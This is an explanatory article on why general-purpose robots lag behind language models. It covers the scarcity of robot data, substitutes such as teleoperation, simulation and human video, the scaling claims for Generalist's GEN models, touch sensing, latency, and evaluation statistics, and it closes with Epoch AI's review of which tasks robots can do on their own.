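Language model developers didn't have to create most of their training data, because people had already filled the web with text for other reasons. That text is also the kind of output the model has to produce. A web page about loading a dishwasher consists of words, so each word on it is a correct answer for next-token prediction. A video of someone loading a dishwasher shows how the dishes move, but not the commands that would make a robot's joints and gripper move them the same way.

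Nobody recorded robot commands on anything like the scale of the text used to train language models, since hardly anyone had a use for them. Ben Levin of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, says in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that "you can't just search the web for millions of examples". Someone has to buy the robots, find places to run them and record each movement.

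### How big is the gap?

The researcher Karl Pertsch told Davison that around 2023, the largest datasets in robotics research contained a few tens of hours of recordings. Pertsch helped organize Open X-Embodiment, which combined data from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot into about 2,000 hours. Training on the pooled data let one robot pick up a Coke can, an object that appeared in other robots' recordings but not in its own.

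Companies have since collected far more. Scale AI reported collecting over 100,000 hours in a single year. Generalist, a start-up that builds robot-control models, claims to have the largest collection. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a total of 270,000 hours in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026 the company had over 500,000 hours, about what that rate would give.

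Half a million hours of handling objects is 57 years of nonstop activity. LeCun estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text that a big language model trains on. An hour of handling objects isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but the reading would take several thousand times as long.

Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot would need. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* (2026) reports that ACE Robotics, a Chinese start-up, estimates about 10 million hours, some 100 times what the company has. It is also unclear how much data already exists. In Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), ACE's chairman, Wang Xiaogang, says the whole industry has accumulated roughly 100,000 hours, but Generalist alone claims five times that. Wang may be leaving out recordings made without a robot, which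 make up all of Generalist's pretraining data. No outsider has audited either figure.

Suppose a company wanted to collect 10 million hours with 1,000 remotely controlled robots, each running 16 hours a day. Together they would record 16,000 hours a day, so the job would take

10,000,000 / 16,000 = 625 days.

That is less than two years, so it isn't hopeless. But it would take at least 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At $20 an hour, their wages alone would be $200 million. ACE raised a little more than half that in the first half of 2026. Text from the web was already varied, but the robots would need to work in many different places and on many different tasks, because 1,000 robots in identical kitchens would mostly record the same few chores.

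Robot developers also use much less computation. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest robot models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much training computation as frontier models in other fields. That figure includes the pretraining of any language model the robot model started from. For robot training alone, the largest amount Epoch AI found was about 10²³ operations, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. It estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, or 5,000 times as much. These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI had to leave out some important models, including Gemini Robotics.

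Epoch AI thinks the gap exists mainly because developers lack the data to use more computation effectively, though hardware may also hold them back. A shortage of chips can't explain it, because several of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train enormous language models. Figures from Generalist fit this data explanation. Generalist's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so it could finish all 270,000 hours in four and a half days. If data became plentiful, developers could quickly apply much more computation, and robots might improve suddenly.

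### What can replace robot recordings?

Developers have several ways around the shortage, each of which leaves out something a robot needs.

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's exact commands and camera views | Cheap hours, since each one occupies a person and a robot |
| Handheld or wearable grippers | Natural movements in ordinary workplaces | The robot's own arm and joints |
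| First-person human video | A huge variety of everyday activity | Commands and forces |
| Simulation | Exact commands and unlimited repeats | Realistic contact, and any scene that nobody has built |
| Generated video | New scenes from a photo or a sentence | Commands, and any guarantee of correct physics |
| The robot's own practice | Its own mistakes and their consequences | Breadth, since it has to be able to attempt the task already |

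Teleoperation comes closest to what the robot will later have to do, but it is tedious. Reuters describes workers in exoskeletons who repeat simple movements hundreds of times a day. Generalist says such recordings tend to be slow and clumsy because the operators can't feel what the robot is touching, lack a clear view and must cope with delays.

Generalist instead uses "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and images while a person does a manual job, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains. ACE similarly puts lightweight sensors on people working on real production lines. But a person can reach around a cup in ways a robot's arm can't, so the model still has to learn how the robot's body moves. For Generalist's GEN-1, this takes about an hour of robot data per task.

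First-person video is cheaper still, because the person only needs a camera. Nvidia trained DreamDojo, a world model, on 44,000 hours of it. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* explains that because the video has no recorded commands, the model infers "latent actions", which describe what changed between one moment and the next. It then learns from a particular robot's data how that robot's commands produce such changes.

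Pertsch doubts that human recordings will be enough, because fine control depends on details that only robot data contains. Force is one example. The RH20T dataset includes force, sound and touch recordings along with video from more than 110,000 robot attempts at tasks such as plugging in USB cables.

Simulation does supply commands and forces, and it works well for some legged robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs, and it could control real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the robot can learn the wrong movement from small errors in the simulated contact between a gripper and a cup.

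Companies often can't buy the data they need, but they can buy computation and use it to generate training video. Nvidia used its Cosmos video models to generate training data for GR00T-N1, an earlier version of its robot model. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took about 20 times as much computation as training GR00T-N1. Epoch AI's 1% figure excludes computation used to make data, so it understates how much some developers use.

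### Learning from practice

A robot can also produce its own data by attempting a task repeatedly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence did this with a vision-language-action model (VLA). Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
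2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps the robot still needs to finish.
3. The software uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the software always sets the label to "better".

To train the value function, the software gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value V of a situation is the total reward still to come, so a V of −400 means that the robot should finish in about 400 steps. The advantage A of an action compares what happened with what the value function expected:

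A = (rewards over the next few steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is carrying the cup to the dishwasher and V is −400. After 50 more steps, V is −330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If it had dropped the cup and V had fallen to −600, the advantage would have been −50 − 600 + 400 = −250. The software labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold that depends on the task, and always labels human corrections "positive".

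People assigned π0.7's quality scores, but RECAP needs people only to judge whole attempts. Its value function then estimates which moments went well. The labels also let the policy learn from old and failed attempts, which many reinforcement-learning methods would discard or largely ignore.

Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The peer-reviewed conference Robotics: Science and Systems published a version of the paper, Amin (2026), but that doesn't mean anyone outside the company has repeated the tests.

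Practice can't replace other robot data. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence then trained a separate specialist for each task. A robot that never manages to make an espresso produces no good examples to learn from, so the method is best at making a robot reliable at something it can already sometimes do.

Practice would cost much less if robots did it during paid work, and Pertsch expects the cost of data to fall quickly once they do. Some early evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, which reports that adding data from a partner company, Weave, to pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. ACE hopes to have its models running in 10,000 stores within two years. If each store had one robot working 16 hours a day, they would produce 10 million hours of data in about nine weeks. However, most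 of those hours would show similar jobs in similar stores, so they might be much less useful than 10 million varied hours.

### A scaling law for robot actions

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error will fall as developers add data, parameters or computation. Before training a larger language model, developers could use such laws to estimate how much better it would be, which gave them a reason to spend huge sums.

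Generalist reports a law of the same form for GEN-0:

L(D) = (D꜀/D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to the results. This is a power law. If α were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5. An error of 0.08 after 1,000 hours would fall to 0.04 after 10,000 hours and 0.02 after 100,000. Each halving is as large in relative terms as the last but takes ten times as many hours in total.

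To find the law, Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve.

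This is among the best evidence that the recipe carries over to robots. The results also don't appear to depend on knowledge from text, at least for the next model, GEN-1, which Generalist says it trained from scratch on its recordings of physical activity.

Generalist also found that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount, which fits π0.7's results. But the differences it published are small. Across eight pretraining datasets, the largest prediction error in each task category was less than 5% above the smallest.

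### Does a smaller error mean more finished jobs?

Next-action error is an open-loop measure, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle the results of its own actions. It can also penalize good behaviour, such as going around a bottle on the right when the person in the recording went left. Generalist itself says that some models with high prediction error produce a wider range of movements, which can make them better starting points for reinforcement learning.

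Even if prediction error were a perfect guide to mistakes, the success rate wouldn't follow the same curve. Suppose a task takes a minute, and the chance of ruining it in any given second falls in proportion to the prediction error. With made-up numbers and the same law as before:

| Pretraining data | Prediction error | Chance of ruining the task each second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.08 | 2% | 30% |
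| 10,000 hours | 0.04 | 1% | 55% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.02 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.25% | 86% |

Reaching 99% would take about 8 billion hours. A steeper law would greatly reduce that number, but the example shows that a company could have a real scaling law and still be far from a reliable robot.

Generalist tested success directly by fine-tuning versions of GEN-0 on 5.6 hours of task data and comparing them in blind tests on real robots. Versions with more pretraining data succeeded more often on average. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. More pretraining data therefore led to both lower error and higher success, but Generalist fitted its power law to the error and didn't give a formula for predicting success.

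GEN-1's results are more impressive but harder to interpret. Each model in this comparison learned the task from a small amount of additional data.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because both versions used the GEN-0 design. The rise from 64% to 99% can't be attributed to scale alone. Generalist roughly doubled the data between the two models. Under the example law, that would cut the prediction error by less than 20%, but the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. GEN-1 also used more computation, a new training procedure, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes to how the model runs. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks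 didn't reach 99%.

The company also showed GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row without human intervention. A robot with a success rate of exactly 99% would do this only about 13% of the time, so either GEN-1's true rate on boxes is higher or the company chose a good run.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced the company's next model in August 2026 and suggests another parallel with language. GPT-3 became known for picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. With GEN-1.5, a person puts a recording of a few seconds into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempts the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across 10 short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings per task raised the success rate to 83%. Generalist says it never trained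 the model to learn from a prompt.

For some tasks, the prompt could also be a recording from a simulator, although GEN-1.5 had no simulated data in its pretraining. Nobody then has to demonstrate the task on a physical robot. But the model had seen an enormous range of human activity in training, so jars and wallets may not have been new to it. Generalist describes the small training updates as close to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that is right, the result shows how quickly the model can apply old skills and is weaker evidence about whether it can learn new ones.

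GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining. Generalist changed the model's design and training methods during that time, so scaling may not explain all of the improvement.

All of these results come from the company that sells the models. Blind testing reduces bias but doesn't show whether the tasks were representative. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* pointed out that the announcement on X included no independent validation. An outside group could check the success rates by running the finished model on tasks of its own choosing. To check the scaling law, the group would need either several versions of the model pretrained on different amounts of data, or a comparable dataset.

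### Is more data enough?

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence expect larger models and more varied data to improve robots as they improved language and vision models. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue that a lack of intelligence, rather than poor hardware, has held robots back. (Sequoia is one of the company's investors.) They don't expect imitation alone to be enough and rely on practice to improve on it.

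Generalist sounded even more confident in November 2025, when it declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It has since added more than 200,000 hours to its dataset. Wang of ACE predicts that robots will have their "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2027 and that broad commercial use will take another four to five years. The founder of the robot maker Unitree thinks a breakthrough is at least two to three years away. Like other Chinese robotics executives, he sees a shortage of good real-world data as a bottleneck.

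Others, including the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, think closing the gap also requires conventional engineering. In an engineered system, one program might locate the cup, another work out how to grip it and a third plan a path for the arm. The path planner can use geometry, so it doesn't need thousands of hours of examples. But Lorica (2026) explains in *I changed my mind about world models* that engineers have to put together the programs for seeing, grasping, moving and recovering from mistakes for every new application. Lorica thinks the engineered approach matters most for jobs in which the robot and workspace stay mostly the same but the objects vary, such as packing groceries. These jobs are common, and customers want a robot that is fast and reliable now.

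The results so far don't support the strongest version of either view. Pretraining has made each new task easier to teach, but reliable work still requires some teaching. An hour of robot data per task probably costs much less than months of engineering, and GEN-1.5 needs even less data for simple tasks. But the models that reached 99% success rates had task-specific training, and π*0.6 needed people to label its attempts and correct its mistakes.

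The two approaches can also help each other. If a company uses conventional engineering to make a packing robot good enough to sell, the robot can record its commands and camera images while it works. A few thousand such robots could supply more data each day than Generalist was collecting each week in late 2025, without anyone paying for teleoperators. But the data might not teach a robot to load a dishwasher, since most of it would come from packing.

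## What makes physical tasks hard even with enough data?

A robot trained on ten million hours of video could still crush a paper cup, because video doesn't show how hard people squeeze. Even with perfect recordings, a large model would take time to compute each action, robot hands would wear out, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, couldn't be undone.

### Contact and touch

Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers. Friction has to carry the cup's weight, which requires

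2μN ≥ mg,

where N is the force from each finger and the other symbols mean the same as for the sliding cup. If the cup is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ is 0.25, the minimum is 5.9 newtons, so a grip that was strong enough before now lets the cup fall. A camera may hardly see the difference. Squeezing hard every time isn't a solution either, because a paper cup would collapse.

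Contact also changes abruptly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered hands, points out that a finger either touches an object or doesn't, and can push but not pull. The equations of motion therefore change form each time a finger makes or breaks contact. A millimetre error is harmless while the arm moves through empty air, but it can make the hand fail to grip the cup.

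In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which plan to train humanoid robots on video of people using their hands, will fail because they lack touch data. The companies hope to repeat the success of systems that learned speech, images and text from huge amounts of data. But Brooks says that in each of those cases engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Speech recognition builds on methods that telephone engineers developed for compressing voices, and image recognition uses a network structure inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

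A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a video from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She takes four times as long when her fingertips are anaesthetized.

The video shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence of what a robot needs. The woman had learned to light matches when she had feeling in her fingertips, and she could still do it without that feeling. A reader of the essay raised a harder case, a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, and that a system without touch couldn't reach into a bag and pick out the right object without seeing it. The bag seems to me his best example, because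 even a camera on the hand wouldn't see much inside it.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks who proposed the Robot Olympics, expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera can record the rubber on the fingers bending, and the policy can learn to infer the force from that. If the rubber bends 1 mm per newton, the extra 3 newtons for the wet cup bend it another 3 mm, whereas a stiff metal finger would barely move.

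Physical Intelligence's task with a key was a little easier than the one Holson set. In Holson's version, published in IEEE Spectrum, someone drops a key ring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to find and align the right key without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked up the key from a table.

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that touch is useful but says everyone in the field knows this. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's home robot, NEO, can estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. Teaching a robot to use these signals is harder, because a remote operator demonstrating a task usually can't feel them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the robot learns from its own sensors.

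Recent experiments suggest that a robot can learn to use touch from little data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) adds a pretrained touch encoder to a VLA and trains it on 50 demonstrations per task. The resulting policy succeeded in 77.5% of attempts on six tasks from UniVTAC, a touch benchmark, compared with 66.7% and 45.2% for two other policies. *VTAM* (2026), a world-action model that also predicts touch, averaged 83.4% on eight UniVTAC tasks. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) averaged 95% on four physical tasks and still did well when the camera images were poor.

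These results weaken the idea that learning to use touch requires its own internet-sized dataset. They don't show how much touch contributed, because the competing policies differed in other ways too. *SimpleTouch* also notes that adding touch during fine-tuning can bring little benefit or even lower the success rate.

Durability may be a bigger problem than cost for touch sensors. One design costs about $15 per sensor in large batches, but the finished policy used touch sensors on a physical hand in only eight of the 113 methods that Abuelsamen surveyed. In an endurance test of a hand called ORCA, the silicone skin on two fingertips began to degrade after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, long before the rest of the hand wore out. At one grasp every ten seconds, a hand would reach 2,000 grasps in less than six hours.

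### Acting on old information

Many robots carry out 50 actions a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. If the model takes 200 milliseconds to respond, the robot should already have carried out ten more actions by the time the answer arrives. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write the delay in steps as

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋,

where δ is the time the model takes, Δt is the time per action, and the brackets mean rounding down.

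A delay of 200 milliseconds is realistic. OpenVLA took 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip even after researchers had optimized it for speed. Language models are usually improved by making them bigger, but bigger models tend to be slower. The most powerful chips are also hard to fit on a mobile robot, and running the model elsewhere adds network delay.

Action chunks help because they give the robot actions to carry out while the model computes. But the later actions in a chunk rely on an old picture. If someone moves the cup just after the robot has looked, the arm may keep reaching for the empty spot for half a second.

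Consecutive chunks of actions also have to fit together. If the old chunk takes the arm left around a bottle and the new one takes it right, switching between them makes the arm jerk sideways, and averaging them sends it into the bottle. Many systems stop the arm until the next chunk is ready, which wastes time and produces stop-and-go movements that weren't in the training data.

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, treats the new chunk like a photograph with a missing area that software has to fill in:

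1. The model starts on the new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one. The software estimates the delay d from recent delays.
2. The first d actions of the new chunk have to match the old chunk, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
3. Flow matching fills in the rest. Where the chunks overlap, the software pulls the new actions towards the old ones, strongly at first and then less and less.
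4. The actions beyond the end of the old chunk are completely new.

If each chunk has 50 actions, a new chunk comes every 25 actions and the delay is 6 actions, the software fixes the first 6 actions of the new chunk, nudges the next 19 towards the old plan and leaves the last 25 free. An arm that has started going left around the bottle will usually continue left, but can still adjust if the cup has moved.

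Black and colleagues tested this with the VLA π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including making a bed and plugging in a network cable. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay. With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as quickly despite the extra delay, while with stops between chunks it became steadily slower. Averaging the chunks made the arms shake so much that a safety stop shut them down.

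The method itself raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) instead trains the model to continue from actions that are already fixed.

Neither version makes the robot respond sooner to new observations. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) points out that a continuous supply of actions doesn't guarantee a quick reaction. With the longest delay Black and colleagues tested, about 16 steps, a dropped cup falls half a metre before the robot can start to respond. The robot would need a smaller, faster controller to catch the cup, or a better grip to avoid dropping it.

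### Fifty steps in a row

If every step of a task has to succeed and failures are independent, the task's success rate is pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task 95% of the time.

This formula underestimates the chance of success if the robot can notice a mistake and try again, and overestimates it if failures cluster, for example because the kitchen is darker than any in the training data. The table shows how much one retry per step can help, assuming the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

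| Success per step | After a failure | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | The task is over | 61% |
| 99.9% | The task is over | 95% |
| 99% | The robot can retry once | 99.5% |
| 99% | The robot can retry once, but a fifth of failures can't be undone | 90% |

A robot that recovers well from mistakes can therefore outperform one that makes a tenth as many but recovers poorly. Most of its remaining failures are then mistakes it can't undo. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it and ask again, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a robot can't restore a glass it has dropped and broken.

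In five of the six tasks in the real-time chunking experiment, the robot could retry until time ran out. On those tasks, a robot that stopped between chunks often ended with a similar score despite making more mistakes. The sixth task, lighting a candle with a match, didn't allow retries, and the smoother control of real-time chunking led to a much higher final score.

Counting recoveries separately from failures is more informative than reporting a single success rate. In laundry tests with its partner Weave, Physical Intelligence counted both the runs of missed grasps and the human interventions per load. A missed grasp delays the work by a few seconds if the robot corrects it, while an intervention requires a person to stand by.

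The best current remedy for unreliable policies is practice with reinforcement learning, which has brought several research systems up to 100% success on individual tasks, according to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* Companies can also keep a remote operator on call, as 1X plans to. Neither makes a robot reliable everywhere. Holson told Scientific American that a policy might stop working with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. He also pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he didn't take a paid ride in one until 2024.

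### Why simulation suits legs better than hands

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. It is smallest when the exact contact forces don't matter much. This is often true of walking, because the robot touches the ground in only a few places and the ground is far heavier than the robot. Abuelsamen cites a study in which the method of calculating contact forces hardly affected how a simulated four-legged robot moved on flat ground, although it did matter on rough, slippery terrain. Developers can also randomly vary the friction and the robot's weight during training, so the policy learns to cope with a range that includes the real values.

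A hand touches an object in several places at once, often close to slipping, and the object is much lighter than the hand. The forces are also hard to work out. If a rigid table has four legs, the laws of motion alone don't determine how much weight each leg carries, and the same is true of a cup in a five-fingered grip. In one test, researchers simulated a hand-like arm holding a capsule in four physics engines and looked for the longest time step at which the capsule stayed in its grip. The results differed by a factor of 500. (The researchers had written the engine that could take the longest steps.)

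Simplified geometry causes errors too. To save computation, a simulator may wrap an object in a simple shape with no hollows. This fills in the hole in a mug's handle, so a robot can't learn to put a finger through it. The same motor command can also produce a different force on the real robot than in simulation, as *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) found for robot hands.

Cables, cloth and food are also hard to handle because they change shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a shirt modelled as 10,000 points needs 30,000, plus values for how the fabric stretches, bends and rubs against itself. *VIRAL* (2025) argues that engineers could simulate scooping rice, picking up noodles or cutting garlic, but would have to tune each scene separately. Doing this for everything in a kitchen could take more effort than recording real robots.

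The latest tools make the tuning easier. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) lets a person watch a simulated cable or cloth next to the real one and adjust the settings until the two behave alike. Simulated layers of thin fabric tend to pass through each other between a gripper's jaws, so *SimWeaver* (2026) switches off collisions between layers of cloth in that small region. Its developers found no measurable loss when they moved the policy to a real robot. This suggests that a simulator can leave out some physics if its designers know which parts the task depends on.

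For now, research on robot hands is moving towards training on human demonstrations. In Abuelsamen's survey, 13 papers from 2023 used simulation for training and 4 used demonstrations, but 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 used demonstrations.

### Hands, motors and batteries

Most robots still use two-fingered grippers, a design that dates from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. One difficulty is where to put the motors, which take up space and add weight if they are inside the hand. Engineers can move them to the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, but then the computer estimates the fingers' positions less accurately. One tendon-driven hand failed to turn a cube for this reason, according to its designers.

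More fingers also make control harder, and Gemini Robotics 2 has lower success rates with five-fingered hands. The choice of hand can matter as much as the policy. In simulation, the $2,000 LEAP hand turned a cube nearly three times as fast as the Allegro, the hand researchers use most.

The motors that keep a humanoid robot upright can also hurt people. When the robot starts to fall, it has to swing a leg out very quickly, and anyone in the way gets hit. Brooks notes that doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and he expects the energy in its movements to rise at least as much. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. Even *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* finds this argument stronger than the one about touch. To reduce the danger, 1X makes NEO weigh only 66 pounds (30 kg) and drives it with tendons, which limit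 sudden movements. Holson would rather put the arms on a wheeled base, which doesn't fall over when the power fails.

Weight also limits the battery. A home robot that uses 500 watts on average would need 4 kilowatt-hours to work for eight hours. Good lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the cells alone would weigh 16 kg, more than half of NEO's weight. A home robot can easily charge between chores, but a factory may need spare batteries or extra robots.

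### What 16 out of 20 means

Testing a physical robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. The real-time chunking study took 28 hours of robot time for 480 attempts, only 10 for each combination of task, method and delay. Many papers report success rates from 10 or 20 attempts, and only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey state the number of attempts.

Suppose a robot puts the cup in the dishwasher in 16 of 20 attempts. The observed rate p̂ is 80%, but a somewhat worse robot could have been lucky. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula for the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of plausible true rates:

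(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An interval calculated this way contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A competing policy that succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts might be just as good. If both had a true success rate of 70%, their results would differ by at least four successes more than a fifth of the time. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points. At the pace of the real-time chunking study, 100 attempts per task would have taken 280 hours.

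Researchers can save some of this time. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a test that checks the results as they come in and stops once the difference is clear, which reduces the number of attempts by up to 32%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real attempts with many simulated ones.

Better statistics can't correct for different definitions of success. One paper in Abuelsamen's survey counts a grasp only if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation.

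High reliability is especially slow to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At three and a half minutes each, the average in the real-time chunking study, that would take about a week of nonstop operation. If all 3,000 took place in one kitchen, they would still provide little evidence of how reliable the robot would be in another.

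## What can robots do on their own today?

Customers already pay for robots to pick goods in warehouses, deliver meals and inspect seabed pipelines without a person controlling them, but as of February 2026 no robot could clean a whole kitchen. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI to find out where autonomous robots are useful outside demonstration videos.

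### Fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain chose tasks that were economically important, used skills that would be useful elsewhere, and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. They looked at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects. For each task, they considered whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, an arm or a drone.

| Rating | Tasks |
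|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse goods; navigating underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
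| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The ratings are informed judgements based on company claims, videos, papers and interviews with roboticists, rather than scores on a common test. They also depend on how each task is defined. To pass the cooking task, a robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the underwater task doesn't require handling objects.

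Robots generally do well where the surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but it can't pick up a glass if its gripper is 10 cm too far to the left.

The most reliable robots that handle objects work in warehouses. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9% of the time. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks items as different as books and bags of candy from storage pods at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle something. It works in an area closed to people.

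Laundry-folding robots become less reliable as the items become more varied. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans.

Most robots take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but only robots at the faster end of the range come close. In 20 hours, a robot that takes three times as long does 6 hours and 40 minutes of human work, nearly a full shift, while one that takes ten times as long does 2 hours' worth. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can fold laundry while everyone is out.

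Unitree's G1 humanoid costs $13,500, 1X's NEO $20,000 and Figure's newest humanoid $130,000. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. They note that a professional cleaner in the US costs about $175 a visit, so a household with a weekly cleaner would recover the robot's price in a little over two years. That assumes the robot does everything the cleaner did and never needs repairs.

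The main bottleneck may be transfer, the ability to apply a learned skill to new objects and settings. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door with keys, but it turned each key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. A robot that can open only the locks it trained on has to compete with much cheaper machines built for the same job.

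Laundry and tidying skills showed some signs of transferring to new homes. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5 tidied bedrooms in homes outside the roughly 100 in its training data. But a new home may be easier for a robot than a familiar kitchen in an unfamiliar state. A robot that can put a cup into an empty dishwasher may not find space for it in a nearly full one, and nobody had tested such variations.

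The assessment is most of a year old. π0.7 has since folded shirts using a robot for which it had no laundry recordings, which is the kind of evidence Rivière and Denain found missing.

### Who is in control?

Most industrial robots aren't autonomous in the sense used here, because they repeat a fixed program, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but most have limited autonomy, so the number of robots a company owns is a poor measure of what robots can do on their own.

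Teleoperated robots don't count either, although they can look autonomous in videos. 1X has shown NEO watering plants, for example, but Rivière and Denain didn't think the robot was acting autonomously.

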